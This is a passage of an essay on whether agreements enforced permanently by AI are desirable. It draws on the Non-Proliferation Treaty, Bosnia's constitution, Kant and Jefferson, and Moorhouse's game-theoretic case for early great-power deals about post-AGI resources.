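The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. The five are the states that had tested a weapon before 1967, and they are also the permanent members of the Security Council. In return, the treaty promises the other members access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

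The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. On 11 May 1995, its members extended it indefinitely, so the states without nuclear weapons could no longer use the prospect of non-renewal to press for disarmament. An amendment needs the support of a majority of the members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member that sits on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency at the time. Even then, it binds only those that ratify it. The members have never amended the treaty.

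Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it about every five years and adopt the final document only by consensus. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without one. The last agreed document dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). An important reason for the failure was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Diplomats said the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

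Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. Diplomats from 130 states took part in 2026, and consensus among that many states is fragile even when most of them are willing. If each delegation had a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, there would be only a 27% chance that all of them would accept it.

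After the main document failed, the conference president sought at least a procedural agreement on strengthening future reviews. Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The same subject had deadlocked a preparatory meeting in 2025, as the Arms Control Association's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* describes. This fits Scharpf's claim that joint systems resist reform of their own rules.

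The failure of the 2026 nuclear nonproliferation talks changed nobody's legal obligations. Experts in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) said the treaty continues, but with less legitimacy. Negotiators had already removed a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, which expired in February 2026. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* argues that states increasingly interpret the treaty's obligations as separate, when they were meant to reinforce one another. On that reading, a state without nuclear weapons remains bound by its obligations even if the nuclear powers do little to meet theirs. Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still found divisions in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

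However, Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Iran may follow by leaving the NPT. In Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, the lawmakers complain of "structural discrimination" and say that accepting inspections has brought Iran no security. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that parliament was debating an exit in mid-November. Later that month, the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly if the country's leadership decided to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

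A legal right to leave a treaty may be worth little to a state that expects to be attacked for using it. Iran, however, was still a member of the nuclear nonproliferation treaty when American and Israeli airstrikes began a war with it on 28 February 2026. President Trump has said the aim was to stop Iran from developing a nuclear weapon, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Iran says its programme is civilian and the attacks were illegal. The United States calls Iran a prolific violator of the treaty, and AP notes that Iran has not let inspectors into sites the United States bombed in June 2025.

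Whoever is right about Iran's compliance, punishment deters a state from leaving only if the state believes it can avoid the punishment by staying. In the game, B stays because it gets −2 if it complies and −3 if it leaves. If B expected to lose 4 to punishment either way, it would get −6 by complying and still get −3 by leaving, so it would do better to leave.

### Bosnia's constitution

The Dayton peace agreement ended the Bosnian war, which had killed about 100,000 people. The parties signed it on 14 December 1995, and one of its annexes is the country's constitution, which creates a three-member presidency with one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. Parliament's upper chamber, the House of Peoples, has five delegates from each group. Citizens who belong to none of these groups cannot stand for the presidency or the House of Peoples.

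Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged these rules. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that they were discriminatory. The Court recognised that the rules had helped to end a brutal war, and that the need for the warring sides' consent could explain why other communities were not represented at the peace talks. But it did not accept that this justified still excluding those communities 14 years later.

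Amending Bosnia's constitution takes a two-thirds majority in the lower house and the approval of the upper house. The delegates of any of the three groups can also invoke a procedure to protect their group's vital interests, and the decision then needs a majority in each group. Politicians who owe their positions to the ethnic rules can therefore block changes to them. A package of constitutional reforms fell two votes short in 2006. The parliament has amended the constitution once, in 2009, to settle the status of the Brčko district. It has not removed the rules that the Court condemned, and Bosnia has held several elections under them since the judgment.

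Outside pressure has not been enough to remove the ethnic restrictions from the state constitution. The European Union delayed a partnership agreement with Bosnia for years, partly because of the judgment, but it changed its approach and let the agreement take effect in 2015. An international official, the High Representative, can impose laws and dismiss politicians. Successive High Representatives have used these powers many times but have not removed the restrictions.

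Voters have found one way around the ethnic arrangement. Bosniaks and Croats in one half of the country vote on the same list for their two seats in the presidency, and Željko Komšić has won the Croat seat four times with substantial support from Bosniaks. His supporters think this weakens a system that divides citizens by ethnicity. Croat nationalist parties say it deprives Croats of the representation Dayton promised them. This workaround doesn't help Sejdić or Finci, who would have to declare themselves members of another group to run for the presidency.

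Of the three settlements, Bosnia's is the closest example of one that holds even though a court has found it unjust. Even here, the politicians who benefit from the settlement do not regret it, and reform requires their consent.

### What perfect enforcement would remove

When formal reform fails, people have often got around a rule while appearing to respect it, let it lapse through disuse, or broken it. The UN General Assembly's procedure for acting when the Security Council is deadlocked is arguably a way around the veto, and the UN Charter's clauses about wartime enemies have lapsed through disuse. De Gaulle relied on the possibility of open breach in 1965, when France boycotted meetings of the European Economic Community's Council for about six months. The other members then accepted an informal understanding on national vetoes.

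Perfect enforcement would leave states much less room to escape a settlement they regret. A state could not credibly threaten to walk out if everyone knew the enforcer would stop it. States could not quietly let a rule lapse, because the enforcer would go on applying it. They would also lose the chance to learn from breaches, which sometimes show that breaking a rule does less harm than people feared.

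The game gives a rough idea of when imperfect enforcement helps. If p is the chance that the enforcer punishes a breach, leaving the bad deal is worth 1 − 4p to B, so B stays only if p is above 0.75. In the original good deal, where complying was worth 3 and defecting alone was worth 5, the parties comply as long as p is above 0.5. An enforcer that punished 60% of breaches would therefore uphold the good deal and let the bad one collapse, while a perfect enforcer would uphold both.

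This argument for leaky enforcement depends on the payoffs. If defecting alone from the good deal were worth 6.5, the parties would comply with it only if p were above 0.875, and weakening enforcement would destroy the good deal before the bad one. Arms control may often be like this, because a state that secretly keeps a weapon its rivals have given up can gain a great deal.

The methods that weaken bad agreements also destroy good ones. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the NPT and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states, and warns that the treaty and these institutions would be extraordinarily difficult to rebuild. A series of withdrawals could end an unfair division between nuclear and non-nuclear states by giving many more countries the bomb. In Bosnia, leaders of the Serb-dominated half have repeatedly threatened to secede. Secession would free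 them from a constitution that a court has found discriminatory, but it might also restart the war that the settlement ended.

Imperfect enforcement is better at filtering out bad rules when people enforce them less strictly than good ones, as they sometimes do. In the 1850s, some juries in the northern United States refused to convict people who had helped slaves escape, a crime under the Fugitive Slave Act. An AI enforcer with no discretion would have removed that protection. Even with it, federal officials still sent hundreds of people back to slavery under the Act.

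These cases are few, and they are well known because they got stuck, so they don't show how often regretted settlements survive. Governments have amended many other treaties without much trouble. But the cases do suggest that the usual ways around a bad settlement work best for powerful parties. The permanent members of the Security Council could reinterpret voting rules that they applied, and France could disrupt the European Community by staying away from its meetings. Bosnia's Roma and Jews had little power to do either, so they went to court and won a judgment that their parliament has not carried out.

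## Whether the content of the agreement decides if permanence is bad

Whether permanence is good or bad seems to depend entirely on what the agreement contains. An enforcer that held the northern United States to the Fugitive Slave Act forever would have done something terrible, but one that held every country to a ban on slavery would probably have done a lot of good, even though the ban would have been just as hard to escape.

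According to the *content view*, whether permanence is bad depends on the terms of the agreement. This view has two premises: an enforcer only preserves the terms that the parties give it, and preserving something is as good or bad as the thing itself, compared with what would have happened otherwise. If both are true, anyone who objects to a permanent agreement should be able to point to the term that makes it bad. People who hold the *error-correction view* disagree because they think losing the power to correct mistakes is itself a harm, even if nobody has found a mistake yet.

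### Testing the content view

Enforcing an agreement can affect people in ways its text doesn't mention. To uphold a weapons ban, for example, an enforcer might have to keep everyone who could build a weapon under surveillance. Someone who thinks an agreement's content decides whether its permanence is bad can reply that the surveillance counts as part of the content.

An agreement's content is harder to judge when circumstances can change. A ban on editing the genes of embryos might protect children while the methods are dangerous, but if an AI kept enforcing it after the methods became safe, later children might be left with avoidable diseases. Judging the content of a permanent agreement therefore means judging its effects in every future situation, and the parties can't list those situations when they sign.

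The other premise depends heavily on what would have happened otherwise. If people had kept the power to revise the terms, they would sometimes have dropped bad ones and sometimes good ones. Suppose good terms are worth 10, bad terms −10, and no agreement 0.

| Chance that the terms are good | Chance that people would drop bad terms | Chance that people would drop good terms | Value if permanent | Value if open to revision |
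|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 8 | 7.6 |
| 70% | 50% | 10% | 4 | 4.8 |
| 70% | 10% | 10% | 4 | 3.6 |

Let g be the chance that the terms are good, c the chance that people would drop bad terms, and l the chance that they would drop good ones. Revision is worth having when

(1 − g)c > gl.

If the harm from bad terms were five times the benefit from good terms, the left side would count five times as much, and revision would be better in every row.

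So on the content view, properly stated, losing the power to correct an agreement is already bad, but only because of the results that power would have had. A defender of error correction could accept this and argue that people overestimate g. But the best-known older arguments are based on a different claim, that nobody has the authority to bind the future at all.

### Kant and Jefferson on binding later generations

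In his 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, the philosopher Immanuel Kant asked whether a council of churchmen could swear to uphold an unalterable doctrine and so become the people's permanent guardians. He answered that such a contract would be void even if parliaments and the most solemn treaties confirmed it. He wrote that "an epoch cannot conclude a pact that will commit succeeding ages" and prevent them from learning more and correcting their errors. His test for any law was whether a people could impose it on itself. By that test, a people could accept a provisional order for a short, definite period, as long as everyone stayed free to publish criticism of it.

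This test doesn't depend on whether the doctrine is true, so Kant rejects the content view, at least for doctrines. He might not reject a permanent weapons ban, since it doesn't stop anyone from thinking. He also believed that people must often obey rules they disagree with. An officer on duty, for example, must follow orders but may publish his objections as a scholar. An enforcer that prevented forbidden acts but left speech alone would preserve that distinction. But Kant expected public criticism to lead to proposals for reform that a sovereign could adopt, and a permanent treaty would prevent anyone from adopting them.

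Five years later, in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson extended the objection to all laws. He started from the claim that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning that they may use it and take what it produces. If a man could leave his debts attached to his land, he could spend several generations' income in his own lifetime, and Jefferson thought the same was true of whole societies. He saw generations as relating to each other like independent nations, with no umpire between them. On this view, a permanent treaty between two nations also binds a third, their descendants, who never signed it.

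Jefferson used the naturalist Buffon's mortality tables to calculate how long a law could last. He worked out that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that a law expires after about 19 years, because most of the people who could have agreed to it are dead by then, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

Jefferson argued that the power to repeal laws doesn't leave later generations free enough, because the people can't easily assemble, their representation is unequal and sometimes corrupt, and factions take over public councils. These obstacles help keep a law in force unless it has an expiry date, in which case it needs active support to continue. Scharpf later described much the same problem in the European Community, where failure to agree left the existing policy in place.

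In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that some debts are incurred for the benefit of people not yet born. A country might borrow to repel a conquest whose evils would last for generations. The dead also leave improvements behind, and those who enjoy them may owe something in return. Madison's concern was that the burdens on the living should not exceed the benefits they had received, which is close to the view that an agreement's content decides whether its permanence is bad.

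Madison also pointed out that the obstacles to repealing a bad law would make it difficult to renew a good one. He feared that regular expiry would create factions, reduce property values as the date approached, and possibly leave the country without a government. The danger is greater for a peace treaty. Suppose A and B have to renew theirs every 19 years, and there is a 5% chance each time that they fail and go to war. Their chance of making all 52 renewals in a thousand years is about 7%.

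His solution was tacit assent, the idea that if people don't object to an old law, we may assume they accept it. This works badly for a perfectly enforced treaty, because people who know that objecting will change nothing may keep quiet even if they oppose the treaty.

Jefferson's argument also depends on people dying. If the signatories stopped ageing, most of them might live indefinitely, and by his reasoning the treaty might never expire, however badly it turned out. Anyone worried about mistakes would still want a way to revise it.

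### The argument from moral uncertainty

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill said that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people today would be congratulating themselves on the moral progress that followed. Feeling sure of one's values is weak evidence that they are right, since people brought up with terrible values can feel just as sure. MacAskill concluded that nobody should lock in modern Western values either.

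History supports this too. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) points out that since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments. Often even the victims didn't see that these things were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the present world is a moral catastrophe too, mainly because tens of billions of farm animals live in misery every year. Opponents of abortion, environmentalists and socialists would each name a different catastrophe. They can't all be right, but none of them would want to preserve the world as it is.

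Even modest uncertainty adds up when an agreement covers many subjects. If a settlement answers 20 separate moral questions and the parties have a 95% chance of getting each one right, they have only a 36% chance of getting them all right.

Doubts about today's values are no evidence that later generations would do better, because the values that replace them are uncertain too. Such doubts support revision only if people are more likely to improve the terms than to worsen them, or if the mistakes they could fix are much worse than the ones they might introduce.

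One reply is that some mistakes leave nobody to correct them. Forethought notes that many groups would agree certain outcomes should never happen even once, such as the use of a weapon powerful enough to end civilisation. If the parties ban a harmless technology by mistake, their descendants can lift the ban, but they may have no descendants if they fail to ban such a weapon and someone uses it.

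Comparing a permanent treaty only with a free and peaceful future is also a mistake. In the worked example, B would attack if A couldn't bind itself for long enough. Suppose a permanent treaty is worth 40, an open future 100, and war or rule by a single power 0. Refusing the treaty is better only if refusal has more than a 40% chance of leading to the open future. This argument is hard to dismiss, but negotiators can use it to defend almost any terms, because they can always say that the alternative is war.

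An agreement between several countries may at least include more points of view than rule by one person would. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) give a very simple model in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, which they describe as work in progress. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat, and four of them would have to conspire, the chance that all four want to is about 0.2%. This assumes the leaders' intentions are independent. Leaders of allied countries often come to power through the same political trends, so the real risk is probably higher.

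The commenter who expected deals between powerful actors to weaken evolutionary pressure also doubts that humanity needs to be able to correct itself. They think people already have methods that work well under a lot of philosophical uncertainty and only need to put them into practice. This is partly right, because a deal can give the people who hold each moral view some of what they care about most, so being wrong about one view doesn't lose everything. But deals handle disagreements much better than they handle mistakes that everybody shares. If five parties agree only that digital minds feel nothing, a deal between them will probably do nothing for digital minds.

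### How hard good terms are to find

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it is unlikely that most terms reasonable people might choose would be nearly as good as possible. If most were, there would be little reason to worry about making them permanent. They call a future *mostly great* if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could realistically reach, counting near-term extinction as zero. They define these values through gambles, so a future falls short of mostly great if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

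They then describe what they call a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live happily, with almost complete freedom, no war, a restored natural world and very little animal suffering. Most people would be delighted with this, but it could still contain an enormous mistake. On views that value the total amount of happiness, a civilisation that stayed in one solar system would miss out on nearly all the happiness it could create, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On some environmentalist views, settling those galaxies would be catastrophic.

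Philosophers' theories of wellbeing differ much less in practice today than they might later. Education, health and money usually help a person whether what matters is pleasure, getting what one wants, or having goods such as friendship and knowledge. A more advanced civilisation might be able to create beings that felt constant bliss but had no friends and understood nothing. A future full of them might be nearly ideal on one theory and almost worthless on another. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that there is often no safe option that would be great on most reasonable views.

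To show how one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future, they suggest multiplying several factors together. For example, suppose a future scores 0.9 on happiness, freedom, knowledge and fairness, but only 0.05 on its treatment of digital minds. Its average score is 0.73, but the product is

0.9⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.03.

If each of five factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others is worth only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them is worth 0.48.

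This conclusion depends heavily on multiplying the factors. Someone who added them instead would say that the future in my example has kept most of its value. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also have an argument that doesn't rely on this model. If value rises in proportion to the resources used well, a mostly great future has to put most of the available resources to almost exactly the best use. If there is a limit to how much value humanity can add, more futures might count as mostly great. But many views of this kind count good and bad things separately, and then a very small proportion of bad things could cancel out most of the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill found only a narrow group of views on which a mostly great future is easy to reach, and they think those views have serious problems.

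If they are right, terms fixed today would probably prevent most of what could have been achieved. The people living under those terms might not notice, and could even change their own or their children's preferences so that mediocre conditions satisfied them completely. That would make c very small in the earlier formula. A right to revise the terms would then help much less than one might expect, because nobody would want to use it.

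If only a few possible futures are good, that is also a problem for people who want to leave everything open. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Later generations would likewise have to aim at a good future. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, think that people are very unlikely to reach a near-best future by default and would have to try really hard. A permanent settlement does the most damage if later generations would have tried, and may do little if they would have squandered their freedom anyway.

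Some readers doubt that anyone can aim at such a target yet. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* says that people don't agree on what "best" means, perhaps because humanity hasn't thought about it carefully enough. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* thinks Forethought has a very specific picture of the future, including an intelligence explosion, and that the wide range of expert opinion is a reason to prepare for many possibilities instead.

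The multiplication model also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction, since every score lies between 0 and 1. This matters for treaties because a settlement that permanently allowed torture could do far more harm than a mediocre one. People who can't agree on the best future may find it much easier to agree that certain futures are among the worst, and they might want to rule those out permanently.

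### The lock-in paradox

In a passage of *What We Owe the Future* that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill calls this problem the *lock-in paradox*, because people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in. If they locked in nothing, the cultures that were best at war might suppress all the others. His proposals include protecting free speech and limiting how populous any one country may become, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. He hopes this would make room for a *long reflection*, a safe period of perhaps many centuries in which people could debate what is good before doing anything irreversible.

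Germany is an example on a smaller scale. In March 1933 the Reichstag, surrounded by Nazi paramilitaries and with its Communist members excluded, used the procedure for constitutional change to give Hitler's government the power to make laws. In response, the 1949 constitution forbade any amendment to certain basic principles, including human dignity and democracy. This took some choices away from later generations in order to protect the rest. The constitution still allows the German people to replace it with a new one.

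According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill has compared what he wants with the US Constitutional Convention. The convention locked in a process for making decisions and left people free to experiment with the results. But it also fixed some content. The Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out any earlier amendment on the subject. It still guarantees that no state can lose its equal Senate vote without its consent. States that could refuse to join made such terms a condition of agreeing, and the parties to an AI-enforced agreement could do the same.

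In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to protect a long reflection, or to stop countries from outcompeting one another, might also be strong enough to freeze everyone's values. He expects values to converge much faster under that kind of regulation than under competition. This is a serious objection to giving an enforcer a broad duty to keep society open, because the enforcer would have to decide what openness requires. The objection is weaker against an enforcer that can only stop states from conquering each other.

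The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, doubts that openness is as neutral as it sounds. MacAskill writes that if lock-in is unavoidable, the values that guide the future should be open-minded and "morally exploratory". Schliesser replies that many people are not like this, and that taking moral disagreement seriously means tolerating closed-minded and cautious views as well. He adds that neither the living nor the unborn have given MacAskill's movement any authority to legislate for them. *Questions about value lock-in, paternalism, and empowerment* raises a similar worry, that anyone who wants to preserve people's ability to choose has to decide which choices matter.

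Forethought suggests making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This would need much of the same technology as locking in specific values. Somebody would also have to decide which sources of change to approve.

### Five terms that the parties might make permanent

Both views favour a permanent ban on civilisation-ending weapons. If the chance of someone using one were 0.1% a year, it would be about 63% over a thousand years, so a ban could prevent a huge loss. It would also protect the people who might correct other mistakes. The two views differ more over the details. A ban on all nuclear explosives could stop people from deflecting an asteroid, and supporters of error correction would want to be able to change the list of banned devices, even if the ban's purpose were permanent.

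A *fixed division of resources* is much harder to judge. If A and B each have 100 million people and take half of everything, the split looks fair. If B's population then grows to 10 billion while A's stays the same, each of B's citizens has a hundredth as much as each of A's. Whether that is unjust depends on why B grew and on whether people who don't yet exist have any claim to a share. A division does leave some room to correct mistakes, because each side can change how it uses its half without asking the other. Trade could also move resources to people with better uses for them. But neither side can recover resources it has already used up, and a group that got nothing at the start may have nothing to trade.

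The views differ most clearly over an *official moral doctrine*. If the doctrine is true, the content view seems to support keeping it for ever. But a believer in the content view who isn't certain of the doctrine has good reason to hesitate, because enforcing it could suppress the arguments that would show it was false. Kant would reject the arrangement even if the doctrine were certainly true, because it would stop people from using their own reason.

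People who fear being trapped in an agreement might want a *guaranteed right to leave*. Schliesser quotes the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks people's basic interest is in not having to take part in ends they find repugnant, and that choosing their own ends matters less. Someone who agrees might care more about being able to leave than about having a vote. But in the worked example, A would leave as soon as it was strong enough to take B's share, so B would never sign. A right for states could also let a dictator take his country out of a treaty that protected its citizens. Giving the right to individuals would avoid this, though they would need somewhere to go. To make the right permanent, the enforcer would have to overrule any later majority that voted to abolish it.

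The error-correction view seems to fit a permanent *procedure for collective decisions* best, since the parties can vote to change everything else. But deciding who votes is difficult. If a country with 100 million human voters gave the vote to 1 million digital citizens, and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber the human voters within seven years. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that denying digital beings their rights could be a grave wrong, while letting them vote could give them control of almost everything.

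Countries voting together would have the same problem. MacAskill and Hadshar reject giving every person one vote, because the country whose population grew fastest could take control. If every country had one vote, around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer fixed voting weights based partly on population, but admit that these could eventually become very unfair too. This is one reason they favour a temporary arrangement that members must renegotiate after a set number of years.

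A vote also means less if somebody has shaped the voters. The writer C. S. Lewis imagined that eugenics, conditioning before birth and perfectly effective propaganda would give humanity full control over its own nature. In a passage quoted in *C. S. Lewis on value lock-in*, he asks who would have won this control. If one generation could design the next to approve of the treaty, every later vote might be free and fair without anyone ever voting to change it.

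### If the content includes the rules for changing it

In several of these cases, supporters of the two views could agree on what to do. A supporter of the content view can count the rules for revision as part of the content. The church council's contract is then bad because one of its terms forbids anyone from ever changing the doctrine. A supporter of error correction has to accept that some things should be permanent, including whatever keeps people alive and able to argue. Both could support an agreement that permanently forbids a few disastrous acts and leaves people free to reconsider the rest.

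Counting permanence as one of an agreement's terms makes the content view more plausible but less informative. The view began as the claim that permanence does no harm apart from the terms. If permanence is itself a term, almost any objection to it becomes an objection to the content.

Some disagreement remains about whether only results matter. The two leaders described earlier can dissolve their treaty by both pressing a button, but they are happy with it and never will. Imagined alongside theirs, a second world could be identical except that someone has secretly disconnected the buttons. Both worlds would have the same history. If only results matter, they are equally good, but someone who values the power to change course for its own sake will think the first is better. I suspect that most people would prefer the working buttons, partly because it is hard to believe that nobody will ever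 want to press them. It is harder to say how much they would give up to keep them. If the working buttons brought a 1% risk of war, somebody who cared only about results would disconnect them.

People also disagree about how much to trust later generations. Someone who thinks mainly of the abolition of slavery will expect them to improve the agreement's terms, while someone who thinks mainly of the Nazis taking power in 1933 will want to prevent them from changing more of those terms. The disagreement is largely factual, but there is little evidence to settle it for a world with advanced AI.

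The content view is also hard to apply, because the parties disagree about what is good. Making an agreement permanent if its content is good is sensible advice, but a dictator who is sure of his ideology can follow it in good faith. Rivals who each fear being stuck with the other's mistakes may find it easier to agree on a way to correct mistakes than on what is good.

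## Whether to settle early or wait

If nobody can yet tell which terms are good, the obvious advice is to wait. The forum essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* recommends getting through the period of acute danger before making any lasting decisions. MacAskill, speaking to Wiblin in February 2026, also warned against locking in today's best guesses.

The long reflection is the most ambitious version of this advice. In a passage of *The Precipice* that appears in *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord imagines that humanity, once safe, will "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". Hanson rejects the idea in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, where he lists suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years. A million years is about a thousandth of the time Earth is likely to stay habitable, so people who think the future could be vastly better or worse may consider the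 delay a small loss.

It is hard to reach safety without deciding something important on the way. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* gives the example of nuclear war. Removing that risk might require a world government or a single nuclear power, but people were supposed to reflect on whether to have either. The forum encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* describes a similar criticism, that reducing risk conflicts with keeping options open so often that it may be a mistake to plan for one and then the other.

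Rival states have a further problem, because the balance of power may shift while they wait.

### Insurance works only before the fire

In his March 2026 paper for Forethought, Moorhouse argues that some good deals are possible only while both sides are uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before a fire, but nobody will insure a house that has already burned down. News that arrives before people have insured each other can therefore leave them all worse off, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect.

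Moorhouse applies this to the United States and China, and supposes that each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would keep 1. Both value every tenfold increase in resources equally (logarithmic utility), so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

If p is a state's chance of winning, its expected utility from the race is

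p × log₁₀(10,000) + (1 − p) × log₁₀(1) = 4p,

which is the same utility it would get from a certain 10^(4p) units. At even odds that comes to 100. An equal split would give each state 5,000, or fifty times as much.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite will accept | Least the underdog will accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
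| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both states prefer an equal split to the race as long as each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Above about 92%, the favourite would refuse the split.

At even odds, they would also both prefer any other division that gave each more than 1%. Uncertainty makes an equal split possible but doesn't guarantee one. Moorhouse hopes deals made early will be fairer, and compares them to choices behind a *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. He admits the veil is only partial here, since each state already knows a good deal about its own strength.

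### How much a delay costs

Moorhouse also argues that states should expect the surplus to shrink. If both states estimate the odds sensibly, neither can predict which way the odds will move, because its estimate already reflects any change it could predict. The surplus falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same distance toward even, so changes in the odds reduce it on average.

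That seems right, but the surplus exaggerates the cost of a short delay, because it measures the gain over never making a deal. Suppose the odds are even today, but next year one of the two states will have a 90% chance. Each is equally likely to be that state. The surplus will fall by more than a third. But if the two settle then and divide the surplus equally, the favourite will get 6,989 and the other state 3,011. A state that doesn't yet know which it will be values that prospect at about 4,587, only 8% less than the 5,000 it could have today.

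If the states wait until one side has a 99% chance, the shares will be about 9,560 and 440. That prospect is worth 2,052 today, nearly 60% less than settling now. Most of the loss comes near the end of the wait, and in an intelligence explosion the states might not know how near the end they were.

When the odds are already uneven, the favourite may gain by waiting. Moorhouse replies that the underdog can offer the favourite a larger share to sign at once, and that both can be better off as a result. But the two sides would have to agree on those terms quickly, and Fearon's work on bargaining gives some reason to doubt that they would.

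### What the example assumes

The result depends heavily on how much states dislike risk. The table shows how it changes if they value resources differently but the odds of winning and losing stay the same.

| How utility rises with resources | Certain amount worth an even gamble | Chances of winning at which both accept an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 100 | 8% to 92% |
| Square root | 2,550 | 30% to 70% |
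| In proportion (linear) | 5,000.5 | None |

With linear utility the gain from splitting disappears, and each state does half a unit worse on average, because the race leaves the loser with 1 unit on top of the winner's 10,000. The states may still have Fearon's reason to settle, that fighting is destructive. If a contest would destroy 2,000 of the winner's 10,000 units, two states with even odds would expect about 4,000 each and would prefer the split.

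Moorhouse assumes that states mainly care about the order of magnitude of what they control. This is plausible for a government that wants its people to be safe and rich, since 5,000 units would be 500 times what each state has today in his example. It is less plausible for leaders who want to spread an ideology as widely as possible, or for people who think twice as many happy lives are twice as good. The people who care most about the distant future may therefore value this kind of insurance least.

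Differences in attitudes to risk can also make trade worthwhile. In another of Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob have an even chance of both getting 100 units of resources or both getting 10. Annie has linear utility and Bob has logarithmic utility, so only Bob is risk-averse. If Bob gives Annie 30 units when resources are plentiful and she gives him 8 when they are scarce, her average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's gamble, which he valued as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units before the trade, is now worth a guaranteed 35.5 to him.

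In the great-power example, the more fearful state would get the smaller share. If A had linear utility and B logarithmic, A would insist on just over 5,000 while B would accept anything above 100. Splitting the surplus equally would leave B with about 2,550. B would therefore have a reason to hide its fear, which brings back the problem of private information.

A deal also requires that the states not disagree too much about the odds. If each thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, each will accept 3,981 units, and a deal is still possible. If each thinks it has a 95% chance, together they will demand 12,620 units when only 10,000 are available. With square-root utility, a deal fails once both put their chances above about 70%. Rivals who each expect to win the AI race may see little need to insure against losing.

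The case for settling early also depends heavily on the prospect of losing nearly everything. If the loser would keep 1,000 units and the winner would get 9,000, the gamble would be worth 3,000 instead of 100, and both sides would prefer an equal split only if each had between a 27% and a 73% chance of winning. Anyone who shares Hanson's doubt that one power will suddenly pull far ahead should expect to gain less from an early deal.

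Moorhouse concedes that if states settle early in an intelligence explosion, their means of monitoring and enforcement will be relatively untested. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's summary of his paper, objects that powerful parties have often dishonoured earlier deals.

If a failed deal simply restarted the race at the same odds, trying one would cost little. But a state that kept its word might have fallen behind a rival that was secretly preparing to break the agreement. Suppose the honest state would then be left with 1 unit. If q is the chance that the enforcer works, an equal split is better than the even gamble when

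3.7q > 2,

so q has to be above about 0.54. Now suppose a year of testing would raise q from 0.6 to 0.8. To an honest state, an equal split agreed today is worth 166. If the odds stayed even, the same split agreed next year would be worth about 910, so waiting would pay. But if one state's chance of winning had risen to 90% by then, no terms would satisfy it. Even an offer of all 10,000 units, with a 20% chance of ending up with 1, would be worth only about 1,585 to it, and the race would be worth 3,981. The two would then race, a prospect worth only 100 to each of them today, so they would have done better to sign with the weaker enforcer. Waiting for a better one makes sense only if the odds are unlikely to move far in the meantime.

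### Signing before people understand the stakes

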